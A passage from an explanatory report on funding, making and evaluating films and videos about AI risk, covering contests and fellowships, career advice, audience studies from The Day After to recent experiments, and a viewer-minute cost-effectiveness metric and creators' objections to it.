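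- Hines, in *Department of Future Listening*, asked for at least $74,994 for a project involving writers, and had no pledges with 42 days left.

More than 97% of Salaba's money came from one donor, who had worked with him before. A stranger with an equally good idea would probably find it harder to raise money.

Contests are more open to strangers, but the two main ones have closed. For *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked for creative work explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. Entry was free and open to people of any age and nationality, provided the work was in English. The institute planned five prizes of $10,000, then added a grand prize of $20,000 because *Writing Doom* impressed it so much. The other winners were two videos, a multimedia story, a graphic novel and a set of magazine covers from the future. With more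 than 180 entries, about one in 30 won money, and the prizes came to less than $400 per entry. That is poor pay for a short film, so a contest makes most sense for work the entrant wanted to make anyway. The judges repeatedly complained that entries were too long, and one thought a 34-minute video would have been great at 7 to 12 minutes.

The institute's 2025 contest, Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, offered five prizes of $10,000, ten of $5,000 and up to five of $2,500. Entries had to engage with an essay by the institute's Anthony Aguirre, which argues against building AGI and superintelligence, and motivate people to act on its ideas. Writers who disagreed with the essay or preferred open questions would have struggled to win. For documentary makers, *AI SAFETY* advertised $8,000 grants for early research, travel or test shooting, but that round closed in March 2026.

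Fellowships offer less money but more contact with peers. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, planned a paid three-month programme for 20 video creators. It then ran the Frame Fellowship with Manifund and others. The first round lasted eight weeks, from January to March 2026, and took 11 people from more than 150 applicants. During that time, 60% of what fellows made had to be about AI's effects on society. *The Frame Fellowship* promised flights, housing, meals and a stipend, but one accepted fellow appealed for money on Manifund to cover travel, accommodation and living costs. Applicants should get the terms in writing before they give up a job.

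Frame's co-founder says in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that 60% of the first group went on to receive funding, contracts or partnerships. Frame had chosen promising people, so many of them might have done well without it. The second round ended on 15 November 2026. *Meet the Fellows* lists 14 people chosen from hundreds, including a BBC and CNN video journalist, a prize-winning advertising director and the founder of a channel with over a million subscribers. A complete beginner would find it hard to compete with them.

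Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026, took more first-timers. Nearly 60 people lived there rent-free, but they had to post a video on any subject every day or leave. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports that most of them didn't go viral, though one fellow's correction of false claims about data centres' water use got more than 6 million views. The fellows described the camp as an unusually good time, but an organiser said it had no HR department, and the application included a crude sexual question to put off anyone who would be shocked by the other people there. The camp's website has a button to apply for next time.

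Critics accuse programmes like these of paying for what looks like a spontaneous movement. Disclosing the funding partly addresses this criticism, and creators whose audiences already trust them have the most to lose by hiding it.

A job on an existing channel avoids most of these problems, because it pays a wage and the channel already has an audience. Cox learned how YouTube works at TED-Ed before she started her own series. Such jobs don't always involve making anything, though. When Frame announced its second group, it was hiring for growth, community and operations.

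### Cox's advice to beginners

Cox warns that the early years of a creative career can mean boring, badly paid work with no clear sign of progress. Because so many people want the junior jobs, those who get one often feel too lucky to ask for anything. She thinks they should ask, because good people are hard to find and employers want to keep them. Networking is also less frightening than it sounds. Much of it is being pleasant to work with and talking about your interests with peers, some of whom will soon be making the decisions.

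More specifically, she advises showing a few strong pieces in exactly the discipline you want to be hired for. She often hears from people who want to draw storyboards but whose portfolios are full of background paintings. She suggests that writers swap drafts with others working in the same genre and for the same age group, because for years she asked good writers from unrelated fields to read her work and found them much less useful. For career advice, she recommends finding someone a few years ahead who has the job you want next, because senior people remember a way in that may no longer exist.

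She also found that running a studio left her little time to write. Fundraising could have been someone else's full-time job, and good creative work sometimes needs a whole day of pacing about and lying on the bed. Founding a company to make one story may not suit a writer who doesn't enjoy managing people.

### Who is it for?

Cox and Harris disagreed most about the target audience. Cox defined hers as "any curious person", especially people in their teens or early twenties who worry about the future and have little power over it. She finds that picturing an ideal viewer while writing muddles the work. It can also let writers justify choices that aren't working, because the imagined viewer always approves.

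Harris said he kept wondering who *Ada* was for. The tone suggested teenagers, but one episode covered gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. It explained them in one sentence and mentioned the gene-editing tool CRISPR in passing. Harris thought young viewers who got lost there would lose the story too. He suggested giving Ada a 15-year-old cousin to explain things to, since she has no reason to define terms in her own imagination. Cox agreed that this episode was the hardest to balance, but blamed the subject more than the lack of a defined audience.

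Harris has the stronger argument about vocabulary, because a writer can't decide which words to explain without some idea of what the audience knows. Cox's own practice supports him. She aimed the AI episode at semi-informed sceptics, and banned a hands-on-hips pose because she thought it would put off women. When Harris described his idea for a Christmas film about future generations, she objected that the content didn't match its audience. Her warning makes more sense as advice about first drafts. A writer can follow the idea while drafting, then show the draft to a few people from the intended audience and mark every place where they get lost.

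### Competing with AI

AI can already do much of the work. A model wrote Anthropic's training stories for Claude, though those stories didn't need to entertain readers. In film, Salaba wrote in 2025 that generative AI could cut production costs about twentyfold, so a $40 million production would cost $2 million. His main donor agreed that the saving was more than tenfold. Both had a stake in the project, and the estimate is based on one team's way of working.

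When Cox experimented with language models before her 2024 interview, she found them worse at structure than at sentences. Models have improved so much since then that this weakness is a poor basis for a career plan. She told Davis that AI was another tool, one that lets a small team attempt more ambitious projects. She admitted to 80,000 Hours that she also had a more emotional reaction, an urge to carry out her best ideas quickly "while it still matters that I'm the person doing them".

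Harris thinks screenwriters are more exposed to AI than painters, because gallery visitors care who made a picture while few viewers know who wrote a show. Cox hopes some readers will keep valuing books written by people, much as they still like to own printed ones. Beginners may be affected first if studios give AI the routine tasks that juniors used to learn from.

Cheaper production also helps everyone else who wants to make a film, but it doesn't give viewers more time to watch. Even Salaba expected to spend more on getting his film seen than on making it. Someone starting now should therefore use the tools, but put at least as much effort into what the tools can't supply, such as a following that trusts the creator or interviews with people who wouldn't talk to anyone else.

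## Judging whether a story did any good

Someone who has made or funded a film about AI risk can ask four questions about it:

- Attention: how many people watched it, and for how long?
- Belief: did it change what they know, think or feel?
- Action: did they do anything differently, such as writing to a politician or changing career?
- Outcome: did any of this make a catastrophe less likely?

Online platforms count attention automatically. Most research on stories looks at their effect on beliefs, which are fairly easy to survey, and a few studies also look at their effect on actions. Nobody can directly observe whether a story helped prevent a disaster, because a disaster that never happens leaves no record of what prevented it.

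### *The Day After*

The most famous claim that a film changed an outcome is about *The Day After*, a television drama in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. ABC showed it on 20 November 1983. President Reagan had watched a tape at Camp David about six weeks earlier, and wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles.

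Meyer, the film's director, sees a direct connection. In *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*, he says Reagan came to power believing that a nuclear war was winnable, and that the film blew his mind. But in his diary Reagan also drew the lesson that the country must do "all we can to have a deterrent" and see that there is never a nuclear war. He could have written that before he saw the film. A Gizmodo article concludes that he thought the film validated his tough policy towards the Soviets.

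Craig (2023), who wrote a book about the film, makes a more careful case in *The Day After*, counting the film as one of several shocks that autumn. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 passengers aboard, a suicide bomber had killed US Marines in Beirut, and Soviet forces had taken a NATO exercise for a possible attack. Shortly after the screening, Reagan's generals briefed him on what a nuclear war would do, and Reagan noted that the sequence of events resembled the film. By early 1984 his speeches were much more conciliatory.

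Craig also says that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and that his staff hid this, which is hard to reconcile with Meyer's account. If Craig is right, the film pushed Reagan in a direction he already favored. It didn't stop him from deploying new missiles in Europe after the broadcast, and the treaty came only after the Soviet Union had a new leader. The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan's mood, but weak evidence that he would have acted differently without seeing it. The film may also have made the generals' briefing more vivid.

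Ordinary Americans' views on armaments and nuclear war hardly changed after the broadcast, which more than 80 million people watched. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after it for *Before and after the day after*. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. People did rally round the president, though many had expected the film to damage his policies.

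But the film did affect how people felt. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people had nuclear war more on their minds and were more likely to say they intended to do something to prevent it. They also felt less able to make a difference, thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and had less wish to survive one. These discouraging effects fit Elizabeth Cox's warning about scare tactics, but the increased intention to act doesn't.

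Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the enormous controversy around it. The film's own effect is hard to isolate, since other news in those weeks also reached both groups. Counting viewers may also miss much of a famous film's influence.

### *An Inconvenient Truth*

There is better evidence that Al Gore's climate documentary led people to act. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments meant to cancel out a buyer's emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas further away.

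Cinemas choose which films to show, and the ones that showed this film probably had more environmentally minded people living nearby. Jacobsen responded that areas with and without screenings had similar purchasing patterns at other times. That rules out a constant difference between them, but not local publicity or advertising that coincided with the film. The 50% increase may also amount to only a small number of purchases, because few people buy the product. He found little evidence that the new buyers bought again a year later.

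In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins modelled Americans' concern about the climate from 2002 to 2010, including mentions of *An Inconvenient Truth* in the *New York Times* as one of many possible influences. Signals from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Newspaper mentions are a poor measure of how many people watched the film, because they also rise when it wins an Oscar or Gore wins a Nobel prize.

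### Experiments with viewers and readers

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning what people see. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter did this in a study of attitudes to autonomous weapons, and described the results on Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards, to test whether a reminder of science fiction would make people more hostile to them. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

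Neither had a significant effect overall. In an earlier survey, reported on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter had found that wording had almost no effect. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the researchers first reminded them of it. But the researchers hadn't assigned them to watch those films, so people who already distrusted such weapons may simply have liked that kind of story. A question about *The Terminator* is also a very weak substitute for watching it. The experiment is a reason to doubt that a label or passing reference changes opinion, but it is little evidence about the effect of a good new film.

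In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a full film, either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his robot carer, or a science fiction film with no robots. Those who saw the robot film scored a full point higher on a five-point scale of how clear an idea they had of what such robots do. The difference was almost as large two weeks later.

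They were no more willing overall to use a robot carer. The estimated difference was 0.16 points, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.3 to 0.65. The study did find an indirect route, in which students with a clearer idea of the robots felt more connected to them, and students who felt more connected were more willing to use one. But only the choice of film was random, so these two relationships are correlations.

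This gives some support to using fiction to convey small ideas, as *AI Fables* recommends. But the students rated their own understanding, so a film that gave them a vivid but wrong picture of robots could have scored just as well. Tests of films about AI risk should therefore include questions with right and wrong answers.

Stories can also have effects their makers don't want. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. There was no evidence that the fiction reduced people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence politics. Saying that violence can be justified is very different from committing it, but filmmakers who present a few company leaders as about to kill everyone should take this risk seriously, and could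 test for it before release.

A more recent experiment used non-fiction warnings about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little or no immediate effect. They also gave a separate group of 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, which they called the "Doomsday" packet. After reading it, this group saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing.

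The first result is very strong statistically, with the data about 147,000 times more likely if views changed than if they didn't. The second is less secure, because the questions about testing were different before and after. The packet made people gloomier about AI, but the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of it, which is the idea that most concerns AI risk writers. Readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards, which is the opposite of what someone writing a story about an alien mind wants.

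A larger-sounding change followed a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk and then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

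The jump in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. People who knew a little about the subject moved most. Of those 15, 9 gave a higher answer and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer.

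About 180 people attended, so half the audience is missing from these figures. They chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and already rated the risk far higher than most AI researchers do. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The event was also a talk with counterarguments rather than a story. Still, the result suggests that a newcomer can change an estimate in an hour, which is encouraging for anyone whose film reaches newcomers.

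None of these researchers tested a film or series about AI risk. The closest evidence comes from a film about a friendly robot and from articles and a lecture about dangerous AI, and it covers only what people believed.

### The price of a viewer minute

Funders still have to choose between projects, and what they usually have is data on attention. Abramovitch's figures for the costs of online channels come from an attempt to turn that data into a common measure. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, took their inspiration from GiveWell, which publishes estimates of how much good charities do per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

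Views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

Dividing by cost gives a score per dollar. The first three terms count viewer minutes, each of which is one minute of a video watched by one person. The other three are weights:

- Audience is how much it matters to reach these viewers, with 1 for a random person anywhere in the world. Most values should be between 1 and 10.
- Fidelity is how well an important message comes across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing YouTuber on AI safety. If the evaluator would swap two minutes of the video for one of his, it scores 0.5.
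- Alignment is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from -1 to 1.

The audience weight can outweigh every other factor. Abramovitch suggests it could be as high as a billion for an audience of only the US president. As a rough guide based on income, he suggests an average American might count for seven. On those figures, Reagan's viewing of *The Day After* was worth nearly twice as much as that of 80 million other Americans. That may be right, but the result depends entirely on a made-up number.

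*Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's short film about superintelligence, is a simpler case. A reader of the post noted that it had 507,000 views and is 27 minutes long. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the calculation is:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer minutes

Taking its $20,000 prize as the cost gives 228 viewer minutes per dollar, but the prize wasn't the production budget. Another commenter thought Shepherd had spent less than $20,000 in cash, and that the total would be higher with her time included. The table shows the score at three possible costs, first without weights and then with a low and a high set. The low weights are 2 for audience, 0.3 for fidelity and 0.5 for alignment, which multiply to 0.3. The high weights are 6, 0.5 and 1, which multiply to 3.

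| Assumed cost | Unweighted | Low weights | High weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 456 | 137 | 1,369 |
| $20,000 | 228 | 68 | 684 |
| $100,000 | 46 | 14 | 137 |

All of these assumptions are defensible, but the highest score they produce is about 100 times the lowest. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good AI safety channels get roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They calculated that paying people the world's average income to watch would buy 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar. *Writing Doom* could therefore be among the most cost-effective projects in the field or only slightly better than paying people to watch.

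People also thought to evaluate this film because it had won a prize and found an audience. The evaluation leaves out the shorts that nobody watched, which a funder also has to pay for under the hits-based argument. One commenter made the same point about channels that collapsed or never took off.

### What creators objected to

The post drew many objections, several of them from people it had ranked. Michael Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, said the post's figure for the viewing time of his clips was wrong by a factor of ten and that he had done only four weeks of work, worth $8,000, on his grant. Those corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch replied that unpaid work is still a cost, since people won't do it for free forever, and counted 13 weeks at $2,000 each, which gave Trazzi a score of 160.

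Trazzi called the 389 quality-adjusted, but his total viewing time was only 4.15 million minutes, so the figure must be unweighted, like the 160. Abramovitch had given Trazzi's clips an overall weight of 0.1, which would reduce the 160 to 16, while Trazzi's own weight of about 1 would leave it roughly unchanged. Correcting the data made a large difference, but a disagreement about quality could cancel nearly all of that difference.

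Miles thought the post understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold. It estimated his costs at $1 million, although he had received about $300,000 in grants. It also left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. Chen said the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up. These are first estimates from a small project, but errors this large make the ranking too unreliable for choosing between two similar channels.

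A more basic objection is that attention is not the same as impact. One commenter compared counting viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of how much malaria it prevents. Another argued that the first minute somebody hears about AI risk is worth far more than the hundredth. Ranking the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes put Trazzi's TikTok clips first by a wide margin.

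Abramovitch agreed that funders really want career changes, protests or letters to the government. He defended minutes as a rough proxy for engagement, arguing that people seldom act on a one-minute clip and often need years of exposure before they change career. He and Chen answered the complaint that the weights are subjective by saying that readers should copy the spreadsheet and enter their own. Chen thought even made-up numbers were useful, and was more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of a minute.

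The spreadsheet is most useful for finding out what a disagreement is about. Two funders who score *Writing Doom* at 14 and 1,369 can see whether they disagree about its audience, its message or its budget, which they can at least look up.

### Getting from views to action

80,000 Hours has better data than most on its own channel, AI in Context. The team expected its first long video, about a scenario called *AI 2027*, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By the end of 2025 it had 8.9 million, and the second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million. Later estimates of their costs, including staff time, were about $160,000 and $174,000. Before any weighting, the first video got roughly 525 viewer minutes per dollar and the second 145, a drop of almost three-quarters for the same team.

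80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and may pay less attention, but more of them would never have found it otherwise. The first video cost about 11 cents per hour viewed, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 34 cents and $34. The organisation considers even $34 good value compared with its other programmes. It says it doesn't have good data on who is watching or whether they change their behaviour.

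Some creators can measure what their audience does in response to their work. A video by the YouTuber Siliconversations asked viewers to email their political representatives about AI, and a commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post reported 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. A collaboration between ControlAI and a much larger channel, Rational Animations, produced fewer. The commenter thought this was because the first video was only about sending the email. A drama can't easily focus on one request without becoming an advert, though it can end with a link that its makers track. An email is only a step towards a policy, and the person who sends it may have been persuaded long before seeing the video.

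Surveys can measure changes in belief better than view counts can. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to humanity, said in the same discussion that the group had surveyed people about its media work and some YouTube videos. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and the change lasted. He multiplied results like these by circulation figures to estimate that 1.8 million people had been persuaded, but admitted that the audience estimates may be too high.

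A proper trial of a film about AI risk would be feasible. Researchers could recruit people without telling them the subject, randomly assign them to watch either that film or another of similar length and quality, and question them two weeks later. They would need about 1,600 people in each group, many more than Appel and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who agree with a statement. Paying each participant $16.50, as Hou and colleagues did, would cost a little over $50,000. That is probably more than *Writing Doom* cost to make, but only about a third of the budget of an AI in Context video.
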